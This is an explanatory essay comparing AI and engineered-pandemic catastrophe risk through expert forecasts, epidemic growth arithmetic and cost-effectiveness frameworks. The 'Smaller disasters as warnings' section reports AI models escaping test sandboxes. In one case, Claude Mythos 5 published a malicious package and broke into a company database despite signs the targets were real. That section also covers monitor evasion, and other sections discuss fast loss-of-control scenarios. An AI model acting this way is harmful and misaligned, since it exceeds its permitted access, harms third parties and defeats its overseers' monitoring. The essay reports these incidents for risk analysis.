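The XPT has figures for pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity, now about 80 million people, but no matching figure for AI. Superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 4% chance of killing that many people within a five-year period before 2100, and biorisk experts gave 10.25%. The tournament therefore doesn't show whether AI or pathogens are more likely to cause a disaster of this size.

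### The 2026 expert panel

More recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

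| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause by 2100. The organisers also calculated AI's share of each person's total risk estimate, and the median was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

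These forecasts are conditional, so calculating an overall probability requires estimating how likely each scenario is. The 10% forecast assumes rapid progress, yet it is slightly below the 12% that AI experts in the XPT gave in 2022 without that assumption. The two groups consisted of different experts, so the lower figure does not show that AI experts have become less worried, but it suggests that the choice of experts can matter as much as four years of new evidence.

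LEAP did not separate engineered pandemics from other causes, but its figures limit how large that risk can be. Under rapid progress, everything other than AI accounts for about a third of the total. That third includes nuclear war, natural disease and other causes as well as engineered pathogens, so the panel must consider engineered pathogens less likely than AI to cause a catastrophe.

Under slow AI progress, engineered pathogens would need to account for more than two-fifths of the non-AI risk to pose a greater risk than AI. In the superforecasters' XPT figures, they accounted for about a seventh. Pandemics that people cause with AI's help complicate the comparison. Some LEAP experts thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as largely separate.

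Other surveys of AI experts give much higher probabilities because they ask about much smaller disasters. The University of Queensland (2026) reports a survey in which experts thought 18 of 24 AI risks were each more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes over the next five years if nobody acts to reduce them. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy and civil rights. LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths, so its estimate of 1% by 2030 under rapid progress does not contradict these results.

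### Who made the forecasts

The XPT's figure for extinction by engineered pathogens is the least reliable in the comparison. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, against 29 AI experts for the matching AI question. The 14 biorisk experts who started included eight graduate students and one professor, and only one of the 14 specialised in synthetic biology. The median of seven answers is the fourth-highest, so one or two different respondents could have changed it a great deal.

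The organisers also found some of their experts through channels close to the study of existential risk. Commenting on the biological forecasts, which Bridget Williams wrote up with the institute, they said they had advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways to do good, and many of its members work on extinction risks. The organisers expected their biorisk experts to be more worried about catastrophe than people at an ordinary health security conference.

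The same bias probably affects the AI figures. About 42% of all the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. Such recruitment is likely to raise the experts' estimates for both risks, but its effect on the ratio between them is unclear.

Participants never debated the chance that a pathogen would kill 10% of humanity or cause extinction. The organisers feared that written arguments might give someone dangerous ideas, so they asked these questions only in surveys before and after the tournament. Participants did debate the matching questions about AI, so the AI estimates received much more scrutiny than the biological ones.

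The biorisk experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They gave an 8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050, but their median forecast was zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by then, whether by states or other groups. The superforecasters were less worried overall but expected about 0.19 such attacks. The experts' 8% may have included laboratory accidents or a pathogen released by an AI system, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

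A panel recruited differently put more weight on natural disease. Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026), in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, consulted 13 biosecurity specialists from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, including people from public health institutes, military laboratories and industry. The specialists ranked five biological threats by how much each worried them, and the researchers turned the rankings into points.

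| Threat | Points |
|---|---|
| Natural outbreak | 54 |
| Accidental release of a natural pathogen | 42 |
| Deliberate release of a natural pathogen | 39 |
| Accidental release of a modified pathogen | 39 |
| Deliberate release of a modified pathogen | 31 |

The specialists ranked natural pathogens as a slightly greater concern than modified ones, for both accidental and deliberate release. But their ranking doesn't measure probability, and nobody told them to consider only disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. A specialist could worry most about natural outbreaks because they happen often and still think an engineered pathogen is more likely to cause extinction.

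Eleven of the 12 panelists who answered the surveys expected synthetic biological weapons to become more relevant than conventional ones within 50 years, and eight thought it could happen within ten. A panel this small, drawn from three countries, cannot settle how biological threats should be ranked, but the surveys do show that specialists outside the existential-risk community do not always rank engineered pathogens first.

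### Four months of argument and a test of accuracy

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion in the XPT moved neither side much, although its designers had hoped to bring the two sides closer together and participants had incentives to share their best arguments. If everyone had weighed the evidence impartially, their forecasts should have converged at least somewhat. Karger and colleagues suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since no one would soon prove them wrong about the distant future.

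The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were. Both findings are reasons for caution about the highest AI estimates, though they do not show that those estimates are wrong.

Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of the disagreement. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 0.225%, and the AI experts' was 2%. When both groups assumed that cheap AI systems would be able to replace human labour entirely by 2070, the superforecasters raised their figure to 1% and the experts theirs to 6%. The gap narrowed only from ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement must be about how dangerous such systems would be.

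By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, allowing a first check of the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

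| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The more accurate forecasters did not agree about the long term, so their accuracy gives others little help in deciding which long-range estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-range risks. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

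Beard and colleagues note that the accuracy of superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, dropped significantly when they had to look more than 12 months ahead. A good record of predicting next year's elections therefore gives little support to a forecaster's estimate for the year 2100.

Participants' scores for predicting one another's forecasts are no better guide. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction by AI at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, both well below the figures for their whole groups. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small group who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may simply know each other's opinions.

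The error about AI progress matters more for the comparison because, by the superforecasters' own reasoning, it probably makes their figure for AI too low. They said they would raise their estimate of extinction risk more than fourfold if very advanced AI arrived by 2070, and AI has since advanced faster than they expected. Faster AI progress could also increase biological risk. In a separate study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts underestimated how soon AI would reach some of the relevant abilities.

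### Which comparison survives

The absolute figures do not deserve much trust. Superforecasters put extinction by engineered pathogens at 1 in 10,000, while biorisk experts put it at 1 in 100, and the accuracy check gives no good reason to prefer either group on this question.

The estimates are more reliable on which risk is larger than on how large either one is. Every pair of estimates above gives AI a higher probability than engineered pathogens of causing extinction or existential catastrophe. The pairs are not fully independent, because Ord worked at the Oxford institute that ran the 2008 survey and the XPT drew some of its experts from the same community. The superforecasters' estimates are the best evidence that this community's concerns do not explain the whole result. The superforecasters had few ties to the community and thought both risks small, yet the gap between their two estimates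 was the largest in relative terms.

Another possible explanation is that people who choose to study a danger overestimate it, and that AI experts do this more than biorisk experts. But experts from outside each field, and generalists who study existential risk, also considered biology less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause extinction.

Engineered pathogens can still rank above AI if we compare the biorisk experts' 1% for pathogens with the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI. The evidence so far does not favour combining the estimates this way on the grounds that specialists understand biology best and generalists are more level-headed about AI. AI experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, and only seven people produced the biological figure.

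How far AI leads is much less certain. Specialists consider AI about 3 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while superforecasters consider it about 38 times as likely. The gap comes mainly from disagreement over whether a few people would be likely to survive an engineered pandemic. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the XPT forecasts put AI at about three or four times the risk of engineered pathogens, but the superforecasters put it barely ahead of pandemics of every origin. Below that threshold, the forecasts include no like-for-like comparison, and pandemics have a long record of killing millions of people.

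## Speed: how soon, how fast, and with how much warning

AI is improving faster than the tools for reading and writing DNA, but an engineered pandemic could spread around the world before anyone had a vaccine against it. These claims about speed measure different things, so both can be true. Comparisons of the two risks use the word in four senses:

- improvement: how quickly the technology gets better or cheaper
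- timing: how soon it could cause a catastrophe
- unfolding: how quickly a catastrophe would grow once it had begun
- response: how quickly people could notice it and stop it

### How quickly the technologies improve

People usually measure progress in biotechnology by the cost of sequencing (reading DNA) and the cost of synthesis (making DNA to a chosen design). Sequencing costs are better documented. The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks them at the centres it funds, and Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023) presents the figures for 2001 to 2022.

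The price of sequencing a human genome fell by several orders of magnitude between 2007 and 2012, to a few thousand dollars, according to Future Timeline (2026). The price levelled off in the mid-2010s, when providers typically charged $600 to $1,000. It has since begun falling again and is approaching $100 for laboratories that process very large numbers of samples. A thousandfold fall over five years would average about 75% a year, compared with about 20% a year for a fall from $1,000 to $100 over ten years.

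DNA sequencing machines also need little labour. One can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year, with about an hour of human work to start each run, according to synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025).

DNA synthesis matters more than sequencing for engineered pathogens, because a designer has to make DNA as well as read it, but its price is harder to interpret. Rob Carlson, after whom the "Carlson curves" of DNA costs are named, wrote on synthesis.cc (2022) that companies have often sold DNA below cost. A lower price may therefore mean only that investors accepted larger losses. Neither the price of sequencing nor the price of synthesis reflects the skill a biologist needs to turn DNA into a working organism.

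For AI, the best-known trend comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The task length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

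A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete does not make it ten times as dangerous. A model that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete five in a row only about 3% of the time, if success on each were independent. That would hinder a long plan in which every step had to work, but matter much less to an attacker who could try again.

The trend is clearest where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, is harder to apply when success is slow to confirm or difficult to define.

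*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the same models, the estimated length of task they could complete with 80% success was 33 times as long on benchmarks as in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as in real work at Google. At those ratios, a model that can do eight-hour tasks according to benchmarks would manage only about 12 to 15 minutes of real work.

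Some real requests may be impossible or badly explained, which would make the companies' figures too low. But an AI system trying to escape human control would also face messy conditions. If real-world ability also grew tenfold a year, a 33-fold gap would delay any level of ability by only about 18 months. Naam thinks the delay would be longer, because ability on real work has grown more slowly than the benchmark trend.

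### How soon a catastrophe becomes possible

No single date applies to the biological threat, because some of the dangers already exist and others are further off. Laboratories can already alter pathogens, so an accident with an altered pathogen could in principle start a pandemic this year. Some scientists think mirror life is more than ten years away.

A worldwide loss of control over AI would probably require more capable systems than today's, so researchers use forecasts of AI's abilities as a rough guide to when it might happen. The eighth wave of the LEAP surveys, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, covered artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

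The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The AGI years in the table assume that this happens, but the forecasts about software tasks do not. All these forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Median year for AGI | 2050 | 2047 |
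| Median year for software tasks of eight hours, at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 |
| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |

Experts also gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039, again assuming that it arrives before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI often leave out this assumption, which makes the forecast sound more confident than it was.

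The near-term forecasts soon looked too cautious. When the survey opened, the longest task at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was almost the level the panel expected at the end of the year. If that figure also doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours in about five months, not in 2028 or 2030.

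This does not show that the forecasts for AGI are equally wrong, because AGI as LEAP defined it requires far more than software skills. AGI could also arrive without causing a catastrophe, and less capable AI could cause one by escalating a military crisis.

### How an epidemic outruns a vaccine

If an epidemic starts with *N* cases and doubles every *T* days, the number of cases after *t* days is *N* × 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>. With 100 cases and a doubling time of three days, the total doubles 20 times in 60 days, which multiplies it by about a million and gives roughly 105 million cases.

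| Doubling time | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 102,400 | 105 million | More than the world's population |
| 6 days | 3,200 | 102,400 | 10 million |
| 12 days | 570 | 3,200 | 32,000 |

The top right entry is impossible. A real epidemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, and usually much earlier, because people avoid one another. But the calculation shows how little time there would be to respond.

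In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, set a target of having a new vaccine ready for first use within 100 days of a pandemic threat being recognised. The first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine was authorised in Britain 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Meeting the target would be much faster, but in the fastest case in the table the vaccine would still come about 40 days after the hundred-millionth infection, and factories would then have to make billions of doses.

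A vaccine could still save many people whom the disease had not yet reached, but other measures would have to slow the spread first. If the doubling time rose from three days to six, the total after 60 days would fall by a factor of about a thousand. Thorstad reported a 67-fold reduction in cases for Wuhan and Hubei, which is equivalent to about six doublings, or 18 days of growth at the fastest pace. Detecting the outbreak at 100 cases instead of 10,000 would also gain about 20 days.

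### Fast and gradual loss of control

In fast accounts of an AI catastrophe, AI systems take over AI research and build better successors, which do the research faster still. Within months, they might become capable enough to seize control before most people understood what was happening. In gradual accounts, companies and governments hand over decisions to AI systems for years and lose control without any single decisive event. Safeguards against a fast catastrophe have to be in place beforehand. A gradual one gives people more time to respond, but they may never see an emergency that persuades them to act.

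The fast scenario for AI depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose AI's ability first doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took.

| Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|
| Half as long | About 2 years |
| The same | 5 years |
| One and a half times as long | About 13 years |

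In the first row, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives unlimited ability after two years. In reality, a physical limit, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would stop this, but nobody knows how soon.

The best evidence about this multiple comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that AI ability was advancing about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that, by a naive extrapolation, AI systems that fully drive their own improvement are less than a year away. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative,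 so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the assessment strongly supports the view that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderately supports the view that progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence. The need for computing power to run experiments could limit that acceleration. A twofold speed-up without a serious shortage rules out the strictest versions of this limit, but the limit could still take effect later. Some advances might also appear only when developers train much larger systems.

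Even a precise measure of AI progress would not show how fast people would lose control of AI systems. That would depend on the systems' goals, what people had connected them to and how much authority people had already given away. Epidemiologists can measure an epidemic's growth by counting cases, since the thousandth infection involves much the same process as the tenth, but no one has an equivalent count for loss of control. A gradual loss does not even have an agreed starting point.

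### Smaller disasters as warnings

Covid-19 is the largest recent warning about pandemics, and smaller outbreaks came before it. In 2015, an outbreak of MERS, a related disease, killed 38 people in South Korea. The government then changed the law to let officials approve new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 the country was testing on a large scale within weeks. Most countries in Europe and the Americas had seen few cases of related diseases and reacted more slowly.

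Covid-19 led to the 100-day vaccine target, and in May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement. But a few months later, the US government cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the first type ready in 2020. Covid-19 was a limited test for engineered pandemics, because someone could deliberately release a pathogen in several places at once, and the first successful attack might be catastrophic.

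AI also produced several warnings in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had found three break-ins when it reviewed its own tests.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a fuller account, covering four cases in which Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

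In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation despite clear evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the episode with stronger clues that they were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

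In *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that the hacking incidents of summer 2026 were essentially security failures, and that talk of "rogue" models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They are right that better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, as the company also believes. The models also kept to their assigned tasks and did not hide their actions, so these were accidents and not a loss of control. But poor isolation does not explain why a model kept attacking after seeing signs that its targets were real.

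The incidents also show how late a warning can arrive. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe, and the company did not find one January break-in until August because its first search had missed the relevant records. On METR's trend, the length of task that the best models can complete grows almost fourfold in seven months.

### What developers did with the warnings

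In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements made after July had not been enough.

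OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, a pause it described in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments, so the disclosed cases may be a small part of the total.

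OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Each run of Anthropic's models lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so even a person who took an hour to react could have interrupted it early. Recognising the danger is harder. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in tests.

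Optimists can point out that these warnings changed behaviour within weeks, before anything close to a catastrophe. Newer Claude models also did better in a simulated version of one incident, taking a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. However, the second escape at OpenAI happened after repairs meant to prevent it, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development.

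Warnings seem to work best when the cause is clear and the organisation that suffered can fix it without giving up too much. South Korea's new testing rules and OpenAI's stronger isolation were both fixes of this kind. A long halt to AI development would mean giving up far more, and a company that halted alone would fear losing to its competitors.

Small incidents also reveal mainly visible failures. An AI system that waited to act until it could succeed might cause no early incidents. Nothing in the four Claude cases suggests such a plan, but Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A year without incidents could therefore mean that AI systems had become either safer or better at hiding problems.

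### When urgency is a reason to act first

Suppose two risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, but almost all of the first risk falls before 2040 and almost all of the second after 2070. It then makes sense to work on the first risk now, because there will be time to work on the second later.

The case is different if an early start date has already raised the probability. Suppose two technologies each carry a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe once they exist, and one arrives in 2030 and the other in 2070. By 2100, the first has a 6.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and the second 3.0%, solely because the first has existed for 40 more years. An analyst who compares these percentages and then gives the first technology extra weight for being "sooner" counts its timing twice.

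A separate score for how fast a catastrophe unfolds can also count that speed twice. In the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, *g* is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and a fast-spreading disease already has a high *g* partly because people have so little time to respond.

Urgency is a separate reason to prioritise a risk when delay would make useful work impossible or less effective. The relevant deadline is the latest date work can start, which depends on when the danger arrives and how long the defence takes. If one threat arrives in 2035 and its defence takes three years to build, work must begin by 2032. If another arrives in 2050 but its defence requires a treaty and new institutions that take 25 years, work should have begun in 2025.

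Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is a further reason to act early on AI. If it arrives in the 2030s, only work done in the next few years can affect how safe it is, whereas if it arrives in 2065, people will have decades to correct mistakes. Donors can reasonably put extra effort into the early scenarios even if they think the later ones are more likely. But some safety research done now will be wasted if future systems work very differently, so waiting also has some value. Waiting has much less value for mirror life, if Kalra and colleagues are right that prevention has to succeed before anyone makes the first mirror organism.

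## Tractability and neglectedness: where more effort would help most

People know more about how to stop a pandemic than about how to control a very capable AI system. But governments and charities spend much more on disease than on AI safety, so they have probably already taken more of the best opportunities in biology. A donor deciding where an extra dollar would do the most good has to weigh both facts, along with the sizes of the two risks.

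### Good done per extra dollar

Effective altruist organisations usually approach this decision with a formula. Holden Karnofsky developed an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, the lead author of the paper on three barriers to extinction, gave it a mathematical form in late 2014. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours explains this version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*:

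good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The three brackets are scale, tractability and neglectedness. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. Scale here includes probability, because preventing an unlikely catastrophe does less good on average than preventing a likely one that is just as bad.

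The figures in this example are only illustrative.

| | Larger risk | Smaller risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe that kills 1 billion people | 5% | 1% |
| Expected deaths | 50 million | 10 million |
| Expected deaths prevented by solving 1% of the problem | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of the problem solved by 1% more resources | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Current spending | $1 billion | $200 million |
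| Increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Expected deaths prevented by an extra $1 million | 500 | 2,500 |

The next dollar does more good if spent on the smaller risk, although the larger one is five times as bad. Increasing resources by 1% prevents 5,000 expected deaths in either case, but it costs $10 million for the larger risk and only $2 million for the smaller one. If each further 1% increase does the same amount of good, this advantage shrinks as spending on the smaller risk grows, and disappears once both risks receive $1 billion. The formula therefore shows where to spend the next dollar, but not how to divide the whole budget.

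Problems differ so much that 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two points represent a factor of ten. An analyst can then add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking if the totals differ by at least four points (a hundredfold difference) and treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. The specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought AI about three times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, which equals about one point. The superforecasters' 38-fold gap comes to only 3.2 points. Differences in tractability and neglectedness could easily outweigh either gap.

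### Defences against pathogens

Some biological defences are meant to prevent a catastrophe, and others to limit one that has begun. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is meant to prevent one, but its record is mixed. According to histories cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Canada, Britain and the United States had ended their weapons programmes before 1972. Programmes in Iraq and South Africa began later, and the Soviet one continued until 1992.

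The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. In 2017 its support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought that hiring many more staff for the convention would be a cheap way to reduce the risk. Doubling the unit's budget would be easy, but extra staff can't make governments accept inspections, so it is unclear how much this would reduce the risk.

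Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer wants and who the customer is. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that only some companies do this, and that researchers have gotten dangerous sequences past the checks. Screening can stop a careless or poorly informed buyer, but a determined one can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Persuading nine out of ten suppliers to screen may therefore remove much less than nine-tenths of the risk. Laws that cover every supplier, and safety certification for machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory, would close part of this gap.

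Health authorities mostly notice a new disease when people fall ill. That could be too late for a pathogen that spread for months or years before causing symptoms. Laboratories can look for such a pathogen earlier by sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater or nasal swabs and checking for unfamiliar sequences that are becoming more common. The 2026 US federal budget includes money to develop a national detection system, and Britain is piloting one that uses data from diagnostic laboratories. Neither has yet been needed to detect an engineered pathogen. Earlier detection can give officials extra weeks to respond to a fast-growing epidemic, but it helps only if they act on the warning.

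Protective equipment is simpler. 80,000 Hours favours elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber-like masks with replaceable filters. They typically remove 99% of incoming particles, cost less than $50 and can last more than ten years in storage. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, estimated that supplying essential workers worldwide and maintaining the stockpile for 20 years would cost about $50 billion, or $2.5 billion a year. Protecting the workers who supply food, water and power would also make the "wildfire" scenario less likely.

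Cleaner indoor air needs less cooperation from the public, because it protects people even if they do nothing. The options include better filtration and far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that can disable airborne microbes. Engineers can measure how quickly a device clears a room of microbes, but measuring how many infections it prevents in a school or office is much harder, because people also catch diseases at home and while commuting.

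Vaccines have the best historical record. Smallpox eradication, which relied on vaccination, cost less than $300 million, or roughly $1.5 billion in 2017 dollars, and probably saved millions of lives. But most vaccines protect against only one pathogen or a few related ones, and manufacturers have to update the influenza vaccine every year. The biologist Kevin Esvelt therefore expects the best defences against human-made pandemics to come from physics and engineering. A filter, for example, could still block a pathogen designed to evade a vaccine.

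Most of these defences, such as respirators, work the same way against a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident and an attack. Preparation may also discourage attackers. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report that treats public health preparedness as deterrence, because an attack on a well-protected population is less likely to succeed. This deterrence depends on the attacker's motives, since someone who wanted only to cause panic might attack anyway.

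### The price of a year of life

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated what it would cost to save a year of life by reducing biological risk. They considered one broad measure, bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Allowing for maintenance and upgrades, Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of a century of protection at about $250 billion. They then calculated:

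cost per life-year = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

Here *C* is the cost, *N* is the expected number of events in a century, *L* is the number of life-years lost in each event, and *R* is the share of the risk that the spending removes. For extinction they set *R* at only 1%, because anyone who designed a pathogen to kill everyone would probably design it to overcome medical treatment. They set *L* at 10<sup>16</sup>, roughly the number of life-years in a population of 10 billion over the next 1.6 million years.

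For example, a 2% risk of extinction gives 0.02 × 10<sup>16</sup> × 0.01, or 2 trillion life-years saved. Dividing $250 billion by 2 trillion gives 12.5 cents per life-year. The table shows the results for the three ways of estimating extinction risk, first with future lives counted in full and then with later benefits and costs discounted by 5% a year.

| Basis of the extinction estimate | Future lives counted in full | Discounted by 5% a year |
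|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power laws for terrorism and war | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

By the same method, preventing a biological disaster that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. If future lives count in full, reducing extinction risk is therefore more than 100 times as cost-effective, even with the least favourable estimate.

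With the discount, the result depends on which risk estimate is right. Rich countries typically consider it reasonable to spend up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life, and only the costs based on the survey are below that limit. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that, on their two lower estimates, someone concerned mainly with the near future would do better to spend the money on ordinary healthcare.

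The 1% reduction is also a guess. If better health systems removed only 0.01% of the extinction risk, every cost in the table would be 100 times as high. The power-law estimates that count future lives in full would then be $1,800 to $5,000, which is still cheap.

The calculation leaves out ordinary pandemics, which better health systems are most likely to prevent. Suppose one pandemic a century kills 20 million people, about as many as Covid-19 may have killed, and each of them loses ten years of life. Preventing a fifth of that harm for $250 billion would cost $6,250 per life-year saved. This supports the spending better than the extinction estimates do, because it doesn't rely on a tiny probability or on the value of people a million years from now.

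### Work on AI

A similar calculation for AI would need a value for *R*, the share of the risk that a given programme removes. There is no equivalent of the World Bank's 20%, and *R* would be easier to estimate for some of the main kinds of safety work than for others.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes work on training Claude models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and on testing whether they remain so in a wide range of circumstances. Capability testing measures what a model can do, whether or not it is inclined to do it. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a team that tests models for abilities that matter to cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action, partly to give officials evidence. A model that breaks into a test system clearly has that ability, but one that fails may still have it, because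 the test may have been poor.

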